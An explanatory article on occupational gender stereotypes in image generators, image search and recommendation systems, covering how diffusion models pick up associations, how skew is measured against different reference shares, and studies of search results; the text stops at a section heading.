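# Occupational gender stereotypes in image generators, image search and recommendation systems

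## Image generators, image search and recommenders, and the stereotypes they can carry

Image generators, image search engines and recommendation systems show occupational gender stereotypes when they tie a job to one gender although the user asked only about the job. Image generators usually depict a nurse as a woman and a surgeon as a man. Researchers have found related patterns in image search results and in who sees which job advertisements. Computer scientists measure these patterns and trace them to the systems' data and design, while philosophers and lawyers ask when such patterns wrong someone.

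For *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) asked six open-weight image generators, which anyone can download and run, for portraits of hospital staff. Each model produced 500 images of nurses, 100 for each of five wordings of the request, and all 3,000 showed women. In five of the models, between 92 and 100 percent of the surgeons were men. The exception was FLUX.1-dev, from the company Black Forest Labs, where 77 percent of the surgeons were women. In the US labour statistics that Gupta and Brown (2026) use for comparison in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, women are 87 percent of registered nurses and 22 percent of surgeons. All six models therefore overstated the share of women among nurses relative to the US workforce.

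OpenAI's tools alone generate 4 billion images a week, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

### How an image generator works

An image generator, or text-to-image model, learns from pictures with captions. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), a Princeton group, published their whole recipe for one. They ran their experiments on 168 million pictures from public collections and had another AI model write one long caption for each.

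In the most common kind of training, software adds random noise (like the static on an old television) to a picture and gives the result, along with the picture's caption, to a neural network. The network predicts what noise was added, and the software adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the error a little smaller. After many millions of rounds, the network has become good at telling picture from noise, and it has learned to use the caption as a clue. If the caption mentions a surgeon, then gowns, masks and bright lamps are good guesses about what lies under the noise. If most of the surgeons in the training pictures are men, a man's face is a good guess as well. The network learns this association without a programmer adding it, because using it reduces the error.

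The network cannot work with words directly, so a text encoder turns the request into numbers that guide the picture. Developers often use a ready-made encoder trained on huge amounts of material from the internet, which is why Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, call it the first entry point for bias. If the encoder's numbers for "doctor" are close to its numbers for men, the result is skewed towards men before the network starts generating the picture. Early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 used encoders related to CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. Many recent ones use an entire language model instead, according to Zeng and colleagues.

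To make a new picture, the software starts with a canvas of pure random noise. The network uses the encoded request to predict which part of the canvas is noise, and the software removes some of that noise and repeats the process. Gupta and Brown used 30 such steps per picture, and Zeng and colleagues used 250. Since *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), most systems of this type have removed noise from a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands at the end. The encoded words feed into the network at every step, so the request shapes both the rough layout and the fine detail.

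Guidance is a setting that makes a generator follow the request more closely, at the cost of variety. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, set out the version now in general use. At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the request and one with a blank in its place, and the software combines them:

guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with the request − w × prediction without it

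At w = 0, only the first prediction is used. A larger w exaggerates whatever sets pictures of surgeons apart from pictures in general. In a toy example by Ho and Salimans with three overlapping clouds of points, stronger guidance moves each cloud away from the other two and shrinks most of it into a small region. Pictures likewise become more typical of their caption and more like one another. The people in them could also become more uniform in gender, but whether they do has to be measured.

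Some generators work differently. FLUX.2 uses flow matching, which learns a straighter path from noise to picture. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) reports that Hunyuan Image 3.0 builds a picture out of small coded pieces, one after another, much as a language model adds words. OpenAI's GPT Image also works this way, and Google has not published enough about Gemini's image design for anyone to classify it, according to *LogicVal* (2026). These differences matter little here, because each method learns from examples which pictures go with which words.

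### Why the gender has to come from somewhere

A sentence can leave out a surgeon's gender, as in "the surgeon scrubbed in", but this is much harder in a photograph of a face, because viewers usually infer a gender from the jaw, hair and skin. A generator given the prompt "a photo of a surgeon" must therefore fill in gender along with other details the user left open, such as age, lighting and wall colour. It bases these details on what appeared with the word in training, and the random starting noise selects one of the likely outcomes. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the same request with different noise therefore gives different pictures. But if the model has learned that surgeons are nearly always men, different noise will change the face and background while still nearly always producing a man.

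Vandewiele and colleagues sorted 15,000 pictures from the six hospital models by hand and found no androgynous figures, although a generator could in principle leave gender unclear by showing someone from behind or with an ambiguous face. Even where a surgical mask hid most of the face, they agreed on the figure's gender every time.

Prompts that name an occupation but no gender, such as "a photo of a nurse" or "a person working as a nurse", are called neutral. The term applies only to the user's wording, not to the resulting images. When Vandewiele and colleagues asked FLUX.1-dev for a "corporate" portrait of a surgeon, 67 percent of the results were men, compared with 5 percent for a "beautiful" portrait, although neither adjective mentions gender.

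Such studies count perceived gender, which is the gender that a human viewer or a classifier assigns to a pictured person from appearance. Gupta and Brown used a classifier called DeepFace and checked it against one author's own reading of 50 pictures. The two agreed on 48, but this shows only that they judged appearance similarly. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that nobody can determine gender from appearance, and that software that sorts people into two genders strengthens the belief that there are only two. The first objection applies fully to a photograph of a real nurse, whose gender identity may differ from what a stranger perceives. A generated nurse has only a perceived gender, so only the second objection applies.

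### Image search and recommenders

An image search engine finds existing pictures rather than generating new ones. It keeps an index of pictures and the words found with them, such as captions, file names and the text of the page. The index may also include tags, which are labels that other software adds after analysing a picture, so that people can search by what the picture shows as well as by the accompanying text. For the query "nurse", the engine scores each picture on how well it matches, often taking account of what earlier users clicked, and puts the highest-scoring pictures first.

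A skew can therefore come in at several points. Photographers may have taken fewer pictures of male nurses. A search for nurses may miss a picture of a man in scrubs because the page it appears on says only "our staff", or may place it on the fourth screen of results, where few people look. Tags can also give people the wrong job. Katzman and colleagues cite systems that regularly tag pictures of female doctors as "nurse". A search engine that relied on such tags would show more women in results for "nurse" and fewer in results for "doctor".

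A recommender system ranks items, people or advertisements by how it predicts a user will respond to them. For a news feed or an advertisement, that response is often a click. The system uses records of who clicked on what to estimate how likely each user is to click on each item, then shows the items with the highest estimates. The user doesn't type a request. The system adds new clicks to its records and uses them in the next round of estimates.

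Suppose a hospital pays to advertise a surgeon's job to a thousand people, and the recommender estimates a 1.2 percent chance of a click for every man and 1.0 percent for every woman. If it shows the ad to the people with the highest estimates, and the platform has at least a thousand men, no women will see it, even though the estimates differ by only 0.2 percentage points. Real advertising systems also weigh prices and other signals, so the outcome is rarely this extreme, but sorting by rank can always turn a small gap into a large one.

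### What people mean by a stereotype

A stereotype is a generalisation about a group that is applied to its members whether or not it fits them. "Nurses are women", for example, is true of most American nurses but not all. Katzman and colleagues use a narrower definition that includes harm: "over-generalized beliefs about social groups that reproduce harmful social hierarchies". The broader definition is more useful for measurement, because researchers can establish the pattern first and argue about the harm afterwards.

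Complaints about stereotyped pictures combine several issues that require different evidence. One is occupational gender skew, the difference between the share of women (or men) a system shows for an occupation and a stated reference share, such as half or the share in the workforce. Measuring it requires counting the women and men shown.

Pictures can also portray women and men differently, even when they show equal numbers of each. A set with fifty female and fifty male surgeons might show the men operating and the women smiling at the camera. Katzman and colleagues describe tagging systems that tend to label pictures of men with professions and pictures of women with words about their looks. These tags may all be correct and still portray the two groups differently.

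A false belief, such as that there are no male nurses, is held by the viewer, and counting pictures cannot show that the pictures caused it. That requires experiments with people, and Smith and colleagues cite some as evidence that images can shift beliefs about real proportions. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) likewise argues for clearly distinguishing what a system does from the impact it has.

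People can also lose opportunities. For instance, a woman who would have applied for a surgeon's post may never see the advertisement, and she is unlikely to find out that she missed it. This can happen even if she holds no false beliefs about surgeons and no picture has misrepresented her.

### Harm by representation and harm by allocation

Researchers usually divide the possible harms into two kinds, allocative and representational. Kate Crawford, who developed the distinction with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, explained it in a Microsoft Research interview (2018). Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds a resource or an opportunity, such as a job, a loan or bail. One example is a job vacancy that a person is never shown, which *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) classes as opportunity loss. Representational harm occurs when a system depicts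 a group in a way that lowers its standing. Crawford's example was an image search for "CEO", which returned rows of white men in suits. The first woman in the results was quite often a Barbie doll.

*The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) describes allocative harms as transactional and representational harms as slower, affecting beliefs and attitudes over time and often causing allocative harms. A job advertisement for nurses may cause both kinds of harm if it pictures only women and a recommender shows it mainly to women.

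Writers disagree about who suffers a representational harm. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) defines it as happening to "someone" on the basis of identity. Katzman and colleagues say it is never a harm to a specific individual, because it concerns the standing of a whole group.

### One nurse, and ten thousand

A single picture of a female nurse, generated from the prompt "a photo of a nurse", is not evidence of a skew, because an even generator would produce a woman half the time. Nor does the picture deprive anyone of an opportunity. Only the portrayal can be judged. If the nurse is wearing a lingerie costume, for example, a viewer can see the fault without comparing other pictures. In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) distinguish this sort of harm, visible in a single instance, from harm that appears only in the aggregate.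 An ordinary picture of a competent female nurse on a ward is not a single-instance harm, but it would be if the user had asked for a doctor and the software had labelled the woman a nurse.

About 13 percent of American nurses are men. A generator that drew men at that rate would produce a hundred pictures of nurses without a man only about once in a million tries. If a generator produces ten thousand such pictures without a man, its underlying share of men is below roughly 0.03 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Its output is clearly skewed, whether the reference share is half or the share in the workforce, even if each picture is unobjectionable on its own.

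Deciding whether it is harmful takes further argument. Engelmann and Susser also describe harm by absence, where a system leaves out a group, and male nurses are absent here. But they would not be satisfied with a set that contained 13 percent men. They recall Safiya Noble's study of commercial image search, in which "nurse" returned mostly women and "doctor" mostly men. Those results were roughly accurate for the United States at the time, but Engelmann and Susser think they could still reinforce an association that keeps women at a lower status. They concede that there are reasonable arguments against showing more variety than the world contains, and name reliability and trust among the values at stake. Katzman and colleagues add that forcing the same distribution on every group can hide the part that group membership plays in people's lives.

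The ten thousand pictures also do not show what anyone believes. They mislead nobody if they stay on a researcher's disk. If ten thousand people each ask for one picture of a nurse, each sees a woman and cannot tell that men are missing from the set. A picture editor who asks for nurses every week for a year could notice, and so could the readers who see what the editor prints. The set does not take away opportunities by itself. A man would have to see pictures like these, conclude that nursing was not for him and decide not to apply, and counting the pictures cannot show whether this happened.

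## Which share of women and men would be the right one

Anyone who measures an occupational gender skew has to choose a reference share. It could be half, the share of women in today's workforce, the share in the training data, or whatever share suits the user's purpose. Researchers often pick one without justifying it, and the choice can determine which of two results looks worse.

Gupta and Brown use two measures with different references. The skew score, which they call the stereotype score, is the distance from an even split in percentage points:

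skew score = |share of men shown − 50|

It runs from 0, when the pictures show equal numbers, to 50, when they show only one gender. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so 97 percent men and 97 percent women both score 47. The workforce gap, which they call the amplification gap, compares the pictures with labour statistics and keeps the sign:

workforce gap = share of women shown − share of women in the occupation

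A positive gap means the share of women is higher in the pictures than in the occupation. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) and *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) subtract the other way round, so a positive gap in those papers means the share of women is lower in the pictures.

Stable Diffusion XL, one of six models that Vandewiele and colleagues tested on hospital jobs, drew every nurse as a woman and 97 percent of surgeons as men. In the United States, women make up 87 percent of nurses and 22 percent of surgeons. The skew score, the distance from an even split, is 50 for nurses and 47 for surgeons. The workforce gap, the share of women in the images minus their share in the workforce, is 100 − 87 = +13 points for nurses and 3 − 22 = −19 points for surgeons.

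The nurse pictures score worse on skew, while the surgeon pictures score worse on the workforce gap. Only 13 percent of nurses are men, so leaving men out entirely produces a gap of just 13 points. Women make up 22 percent of surgeons, so leaving them out could produce a gap of 22 points, and this model's gap was 19. The workforce gap alone would therefore make the nurse pictures seem the milder case, even though they contain no men.

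The measures can disagree far more than this. When Gupta and Brown asked Stable Diffusion 3 Medium for pictures of teachers, 55 percent of the results showed women, which gives a skew score of 5. But women make up 74 percent of teachers in their US figures, so the workforce gap is −19 points, the same as for the surgeons. The reference share therefore determines whether the teacher pictures count as nearly fair or badly skewed.

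### Equal numbers

The argument for an even split is that a prompt such as "a surgeon" favours neither women nor men, since both can be surgeons. Without a reason to favour either, a system should show both equally often. *Fair Diffusion* (2023), which presents a method for steering image generators, explicitly assumes equal proportions, while conceding that gender is not binary.

Sadeghiani (2024) writes in *Generative AI Carries Non-Democratic Biases and Stereotypes* that political theorists have treated diversity in the job market as an essential sign of democracy. This premise could support the same conclusion about pictures, but only with the added assumption that pictures affect who gets the jobs.

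Critics of equal shares can answer that the workforce gives a reason to depart from them. If 78 percent of surgeons are men, a surgeon about whom nothing else is known is probably a man. Smith and colleagues object that equal shares ignore such base rates. They add that a developer can reach 50/50 and still serve one group worse, which could happen if the model drew women less well.

Defenders of an even split can reply that base rates help with guessing a real surgeon's gender, but a generated surgeon is not a real person, so there is no fact to guess. This is a good reply for a single picture but a weaker one for a large set, which viewers may take as a guide to the profession's actual gender makeup.

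Some writers would show women in more than half of the pictures. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) uses the example of a request for ten pictures of CEOs. Matching labour statistics might mean showing one woman, parity five, and affirmative action ten. The paper mentions two philosophical defences of affirmative action: Judith Jarvis Thomson's, which treats it as compensation for exclusion from workplaces, and Thomas Nagel's, which appeals to the common good. The compensation argument applies poorly to pictures, because a picture of a female CEO gives nothing to a woman whom a company passed over. The common good could still justify such pictures if they changed who applied or got hired, but that would need evidence.

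A target of 50 percent women could mean that each group gets the same share, or that each group gets its share of the population. The two are nearly the same for women and men, but not for racial groups. Marketplace's *Solutions to AI image bias raise their own ethical questions* (2023) gives the example of Adobe's image generator Firefly. About 14 percent of the doctors it generates should be Black, which matches the US population, although only 6 percent of American doctors are Black. Someone who defends 50 percent women because women are half the population is therefore committed to 14 percent Black doctors, not to equal numbers of every racial group.

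### The present workforce

People learn from pictures what the world is like, including places they never visit. If people learn about surgeons from a set of pictures, those pictures should be accurate. Labour statistics are the best record of who does the job, so about 22 percent of the surgeons shown should be women, at least in the United States.

But the record also contains the effects of past unfairness. If hospitals and medical schools kept women out of surgery, the 22 percent partly measures their exclusion, and a system that copies it helps make that exclusion look normal. Engelmann and Susser raised this kind of worry about search results for "nurse" and "doctor".

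Defenders of the workforce share can reply with an argument from the philosopher Silk (2024) that correcting biased data can distort people's understanding of society, and that people also have a responsibility to correct the practices behind the data. For example, a hospital whose website shows equal numbers of female and male surgeons may look as if it has already solved its problem. But Silk doesn't conclude that systems should always copy the world. He sees a moral risk in deciding how far they should reflect society as it is and how far they should reflect "something better", and he leaves the balance open.

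This question draws on an older dispute over whether common stereotypes are accurate. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) describes one side as holding that stereotypes spread because they capture something people can observe, and the other as holding that they are often exaggerated or illusory. Labour statistics can settle factual questions such as how many nurses are women. They cannot confirm or refute the judgements that stereotypes usually also carry, for instance that women are suited to caring and men to command.

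Even the factual part can be hard to check. Guilbeault and colleagues studied age because it can be measured objectively. Across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, women looked younger than men, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between them in the workforce. The census does not break down age by gender for individual occupations, so the researchers compared whole industries. In production and in services, women were older than men in every census year they examined, while in Google Images the men were older. Search results could therefore show the right share of women and still misrepresent their ages.

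### The training data

One could judge a generator by how closely its output resembles the examples it learned from. This standard assumes that a model is at fault only for what it adds to them. If 90 percent of the surgeons in the training pictures are men, and so are 90 percent of the surgeons the model draws, then the model has added nothing, and any fault lies with the people who took, published and collected the pictures. Silk similarly writes that the absence of female CEOs "is not the algorithm's fault".

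Richter and colleagues borrow a distinction from Owain Evans and co-authors. A system is truthful when its output matches the world, and honest when its output matches what it has learned from its data. A generator that copies its training data faithfully is honest in this sense even if the data are badly unrepresentative.

Reproducing the training data faithfully does little for viewers, who get the same impression from a hundred male surgeons whether the skew began in the data or in the model. Nobody chose the web as a standard of fairness, and the age figures from Guilbeault and colleagues are evidence that its content differs from the actual workforce. Developers also choose which data to use, so they bear some responsibility for the result.

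There is little reason to make the output match the share of women and men in the training data, but comparing the two shows where a skew arose and therefore what to repair. Researchers call any extra skew in the output "amplification".

### What the user needs

The other three standards treat every request for a surgeon alike. The fourth judges a tool by how well its pictures suit their purpose, so it sets no single right share for "surgeon". A careers poster, a news story about staff shortages and a film storyboard need different people in them.

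On this view, quality matters as well as numbers. Smith and colleagues list a standard called performance parity, under which a model should work equally well for every group. If a user asks for a male nurse, the picture should be as convincing as one of a female nurse, even if the model rarely draws male nurses when the prompt doesn't specify a gender.

A neutral prompt does not indicate what the picture is for, so the system needs a default. Other people will also see the picture, and it may harm some of them. One answer is to find out what most users want and make that the default.

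Richter and colleagues studied this question with 719 people in the United States. Each participant first estimated the share of women or men in several groups, including CEOs, firefighters and nurses, with unrelated questions mixed in to hide the purpose. The participant then looked at eleven images of one of those groups, each showing ten people, with the number of women ranging from zero to ten, and judged which mix was appropriate. In every group, the average answer was closer to the participants' own estimate of reality than to an even split. The answer matched the participant's estimate exactly in 26 percent of cases. Only 5 percent of answers called for equal numbers, and 12 percent would have made the majority gender the minority. The participants' own gender and their score on a scale of sexist attitudes made no significant difference.

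This supports the workforce share less than it may seem to. Participants wanted pictures to match reality as they perceived it, and they thought that 24 percent of nurses were men, nearly twice the true figure. They preferred a share about ten points higher than their estimate, roughly a third. A generator that followed their average preference would show men as nurses at more than twice their actual share in American hospitals. Richter and colleagues accept that preferences cannot settle what is ethical. They ask designers who depart from users' expectations to state which values they are following.

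Their test also differs from ordinary use. Participants saw ten people at once and could judge the mix, but someone who asks for a portrait of a nurse sees one person.

### One picture per user

A single portrait shows one gender, so a system can match the share of women in an occupation only across many portraits. If 87 percent of nurses are women and the system always draws the more likely gender, 100 percent of the nurses it draws will be women.

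Each of those pictures may still be the best available guess. Suppose someone checks every generated nurse against a real American nurse picked at random. A system that always draws a woman matches the real nurse's gender 87 percent of the time. A system that draws women 87 percent of the time and men 13 percent of the time matches less often:

0.87 × 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.13 ≈ 0.77, or 77 percent

A developer who rewards the best single guess therefore pushes the model towards showing only one gender. In an occupation with 52 percent women, always drawing a woman raises the rate of matches only from just over 50 percent to 52 percent, but it removes all men from the images.

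The table applies three simple rules to the two hospital occupations and adds the results from Stable Diffusion XL.

| How the gender is chosen | Nurses: women shown | Skew score | Workforce gap | Surgeons: women shown | Skew score | Workforce gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likelier gender | 100% | 50 | +13 | 0% | 50 | −22 |
| In proportion to the workforce | 87% | 37 | 0 | 22% | 28 | 0 |
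| By tossing a coin | 50% | 0 | −37 | 50% | 0 | +28 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100% | 50 | +13 | 3% | 47 | −19 |

Stable Diffusion XL comes within three points of always choosing the more likely gender. Smith and colleagues describe a similar general tendency for models to default to the most probable group. The table also shows that no rule can bring both measures to zero for these occupations, because that is possible only where the workforce is evenly split.

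If an image generator sampled in proportion to the workforce, 1,300 of every 10,000 users would get a male nurse. This would correct the overall share, but most individual users would notice little difference. Among users who each received four pictures, 57 percent would still see only women, and with ten pictures a quarter would. The problem is easier to solve in image search, because a search engine returns a whole page and can include one or two men among the first ten nurses.

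Sampling amounts to a lottery, which philosophers have discussed as a fair way to hand out things that people cannot share. Richter and colleagues cite John Broome on organs and Michael Sandel on university places. They also report that the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and co-authors considered randomisation for image generators but thought it might be too complex, pointing to Google Gemini's trouble with historical figures.

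Some users would not want gender to be picked at random. In 14 percent of answers in the experiment by Richter and colleagues, participants asked for ten out of ten people of the majority gender, although they knew that the group was mixed. The researchers suspect that they wanted a typical example. Always picking the more likely gender suits each of these users, but a system that does so for everyone produces the most extreme skew.

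### Matching a prompt to a line in the statistics

Using the workforce share also requires choosing which labour category to compare with the prompt. Gupta and Brown compared "scientist" with a US category covering the life, physical and social sciences, which is 48 percent women. They put the share of women at about 20 percent among physicists and 75 percent among psychologists. In images from the four models they tested, women made up between 1 and 18 percent of scientists. That is 30 to 47 points below the share for the whole category, but only 2 to 19 points below the share among physicists.

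The category is also broader than its name suggests. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*, about 30 percent of the category's 1.86 million workers in 2025 were technicians. A narrower category may have no usable figure. The Bureau does not publish the share of women for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, and it counts only 24,000 astronomers and physicists.

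The right share is even harder to choose for "cleaner", because the word covers several occupations. About 29 percent of American janitors and building cleaners are women, compared with about 89 percent of maids and housekeeping cleaners. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46 percent, which matches neither job, and warned that it should be treated with caution. Women made up 8 to 20 percent of the models' pictures, which is 9 to 21 points too low for janitors and 69 to 81 points too low for maids. The best result nearly matches the Bureau's figure for people who clean vehicles and equipment, 20.7 percent of whom are women. Details in the pictures could help identify the right category, since a mop in an office corridor suggests a janitor and a freshly made hotel bed suggests a housekeeping cleaner.

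Even for "CEO", the share of women depends on which chief executives are counted. Women are 31 percent of chief executives in the labour statistics that Gupta and Brown use, but about 10 percent of those who run Fortune 500 companies, according to Richter and colleagues.

The share of women in an occupation also varies by country. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) sorts occupations into five bands by the share of their workers in Finland who are women, and notes that some would fall into a different band elsewhere. The same pictures could therefore match the workforce in one country but not in another. Using the figures for the user's own country would help only partly, because an editor in Helsinki may be illustrating an article about hospitals in Texas.

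Using a workforce share as the standard also means choosing a year. The American Institute for Boys and Men found that the shares of women and men had changed a lot in some American occupations over fifty years and hardly at all in others. An even split requires no choice of category, country or year, which is a practical reason to use it but does not show that equal numbers are right.

An even split does worst in historical scenes. Marketplace reports that Firefly, asked for a Supreme Court justice of the 1960s, was quite likely to draw a woman, although no woman joined the Court until the 1980s. Matching the present workforce would also be wrong. The reference would have to be the workforce of the period shown, which for this Court means no women. Matching the training data might do better by accident, because photographs of the Court from those years show men. Users' needs depend on the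 task, and illustrations for a history textbook allow less freedom than those for a novel set in an alternative past. Richter and colleagues draw the line at verifiable facts, which can make a historical picture plainly inaccurate but don't settle what a general request for "a CEO" should produce.

Researchers who have chosen a target share must also decide how far from it a result can acceptably fall. Smith and colleagues find that most studies either set no standard or measure the distance from an ideal without stating what distance is acceptable. They report that in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5 percent of the US workforce figures. Many studies are too small to apply a test that strict. Gupta and Brown generated 100 pictures for each occupation and model, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either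 way when the true share is near half. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take nearly 400 pictures.

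## Gender in image search results and its effect on beliefs

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) compared the proportions of women and men in Google's image results with US labour statistics, then altered the results to see whether viewers' beliefs changed. In July 2013 they downloaded the top 100 pictures for each of 96 occupations, and three paid online workers labelled the gender of the people in every picture. They kept 45 occupations and dropped those for which they could not count women and men reliably. For example, many pictures of hairdressers also showed a client, "baker" returned people with the surname Baker, and most firefighters were dark silhouettes whose gender the labellers could not agree on.

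For an occupation in which half the workers are women, the results imply that about 45 percent of the pictures would show women (95 percent confidence interval: 39 to 48 percent). Kay and colleagues also suspected that the pictures make male-dominated jobs look even more male and female-dominated jobs even more female. The evidence for this exaggeration was weaker. A model that included it fitted the data better than one that didn't, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). If women are underrepresented and imbalances are also exaggerated, the two effects add up in male-dominated jobs and nearly cancel out in female-dominated ones. For "CEO", women made up 11 percent of the results but 27 percent of American chief executives, according to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), a workforce gap of −16 points.

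Later counts also found too few women. Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) reports that men were overrepresented in most of the jobs it covered, and that women appeared lower on the page in many of them. According to HR Dive, men were 60 percent of the people in 10,000 pictures but 54 percent of the workers in the 105 occupations. HR Dive also reports that the results showed more gender diversity, on average, than the jobs have. That fits poorly with the 2013 finding that image results exaggerate stereotypes, so the other 2013 finding, that they show too few women overall, is firmer.

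In *An Image of Society*, Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with workforce data from 2020. For occupations where half the workers were women, they found 42 percent women in the results. This figure lies within the earlier confidence interval, which suggests that the results had changed little rather than become worse. People of colour were also underrepresented, making up 16 percent of the pictures for an occupation where they were 22 percent of the workers.

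### Pictures, text and the census

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, studied Google image results for 3,495 categories of people from WordNet, a database of English words. The categories included occupations such as "doctor" and roles such as "neighbour". In August 2020 they collected the top 100 images for each category, 349,500 in all, using new accounts so that earlier searches could not affect the results. They hired 6,392 online workers to label the gender of the faces. Three workers judged each face, and the majority decided the label. All three agreed for 91 percent of the images. The main searches ran from New York, and searches from five other cities, including Bangalore and Frankfurt, showed the same pattern.

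Each category received a score based on the faces in its pictures:

gender score = 2 × share of men − 1

A score of −1 means that all the faces were female, 0 means an even split, and 1 means that all were male.

The researchers measured gender in text less directly, using a word embedding, a model that gives each word a position in a space with hundreds of dimensions so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. This one was trained on more than 100 billion words from Google News. They compared each category's distance from words such as "she" and "woman" with its distance from words such as "he" and "man". The raw scores ranged only from −0.42 for "chairwoman" to 0.33 for "guy", so the researchers rescaled them to fill the same range as the image scores.

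Pictures and text tended to lean towards the same gender, with a correlation of 0.5 across the 2,986 categories that had both scores. But the pictures leaned more strongly, in both female and male categories. The average score was 0.14 for pictures, which means 57 percent men, and 0.03 for text.

The "more than four times" difference that Guilbeault and colleagues report between these averages depends partly on the stretching, because text scores are not proportions. They found the same pattern when they adjusted the scale in other ways. Their later experiment, which did not use word positions, also supports it. Participants looked up occupations online, and annotators judged directly whether each picture or written description indicated a gender. The pictures were more strongly gendered, by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, largely because text can more easily leave gender out.

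The pictures were more skewed than the text, but about as accurate when compared with US labour statistics. For the 685 occupations that the researchers could match to those statistics, the average score was 0.08 in the statistics, or 54 percent men, 0.15 in pictures, or about 57.5 percent, and 0 in text, or 50 percent. On average, the pictures therefore overstated the share of men by about 3.5 percentage points, and the text understated it by about 4. The pictures were closer than the text to the expectations of another 2,500 people, who rated which gender they expected in each category. Compared with their ratings, the pictures were too male by 0.025 and the text too female by 0.084.

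The pictures came most often from personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock photo sites. Guilbeault and colleagues think bloggers' choices and the tastes of news readers and picture buyers partly explain the skew. Image generators learn from web pictures like these.

### Other countries and other wordings

Occupations are hard to compare across languages because many languages use different words for men and women in the same job, such as *el doctor* and *la doctora* in Spanish. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) therefore searched for "person" in each country's main language, using an internet connection in that country. They compared the share of men in the first 100 results with an index of gender inequality in work, education, health and politics.

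Countries with more inequality tended to have more men in their results. The correlation was 0.47 across 37 countries, and 0.50 three months later across 52 countries, so the index accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Men made up about 90 percent of the results in Hungary and Turkey, half in Iceland and Finland, and 30 percent in Belgium. For the 30 countries in both rounds, the two sets of results correlated at only 0.60, which suggests that a single search is an unreliable measure. The comparison also cannot show that a country's inequality caused its results, because countries differ in other ways that could affect them, such as how many web pages exist in their language.

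Small changes in a query's wording can also alter the results within one country. *Representativeness and face-ism* (2022) compared image results for "person" and "intelligent person" on Google, Bing, Baidu and Yandex. Both queries returned fewer women than men overall. The skew for "person" was largest on Bing and Yandex, while adding "intelligent" tilted the results further towards men on Google and Baidu.

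After researchers drew attention to gender skew in image results for some professions, Google and other companies quickly acted to fix it, according to Feng and Shah (2022) in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* They tested how far the correction went by adding a country to the job title, as in "CEO United States", on Google, Baidu, Naver and Yandex, and found that such queries could return highly skewed results. The University of Washington describes one case in which a search for "CEO" returned a share of women in line with current statistics, but "CEO United States" returned fewer women.

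One would expect this result if engineers had adjusted only the best-known queries. Outsiders cannot confirm that they did, because the companies do not reveal how they rank pictures. Metaxa and colleagues found that results across many occupations had hardly improved by 2020, which also suggests that the fix was narrow. Both checks are several years old, however, and the search engines may have changed since.

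Neither check measures how often people see skewed results in ordinary use. Even if the results for "CEO" are heavily skewed, few people will see them if hardly anyone searches for that word alone. *Perceptions in Pixels* criticises earlier research for relying on queries that researchers picked by hand, such as "doctor" and "engineer", and instead examines the images returned for real users' searches.

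### How the pictures portray women and men

Kay and colleagues noticed that many of the women in their search results for "construction worker" were sexualised caricatures who almost certainly did not work in construction. To see whether this was a wider pattern, they had online workers rate the top eight pictures of women and of men for each occupation. The raters tended to judge pictures that matched an occupation's majority gender as looking more professional, competent and trustworthy, and less inappropriate. It is unclear from the ratings whether the pictures of the minority gender really were worse, or whether the raters found a competent female builder less convincing because of their own stereotypes.

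*Representativeness and face-ism* also measured how much of each picture the face took up compared with the body, a ratio that is often lower for women. Across 24 comparisons, covering both this ratio and the numbers of women and men shown, the paper found a significant bias against women in 13, no significant difference in seven, and the opposite bias in four.

The 2025 study by Guilbeault and colleagues, which found that women look younger than men online, relied partly on labellers who could have misjudged people's ages. The researchers therefore also used pictures of celebrities whose real ages were on record. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in pictures from the film database IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google Images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. The entertainment industry's hiring habits may explain part of this gap. In the pictures of occupations, men were more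 likely to look older than women in jobs with higher status or pay, but the correlations were only about 0.1.

The researchers found a similar association between women and youth in text written by an AI model. In June 2024 they used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to produce nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. When the request gave a woman's name, the model made the applicant on average 1.6 years younger, with 0.9 years less experience, than when it gave a man's name. The model then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants tended to score higher, but each additional year of age added 0.04 points more for men than for women, or 1.2 points over thirty years. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men. Because the model invented all the applicants, the test does not show how it would score real people, but a one-point gap could still decide who makes a shortlist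 if many applicants have nearly equal scores.

### What altered results do to viewers' estimates

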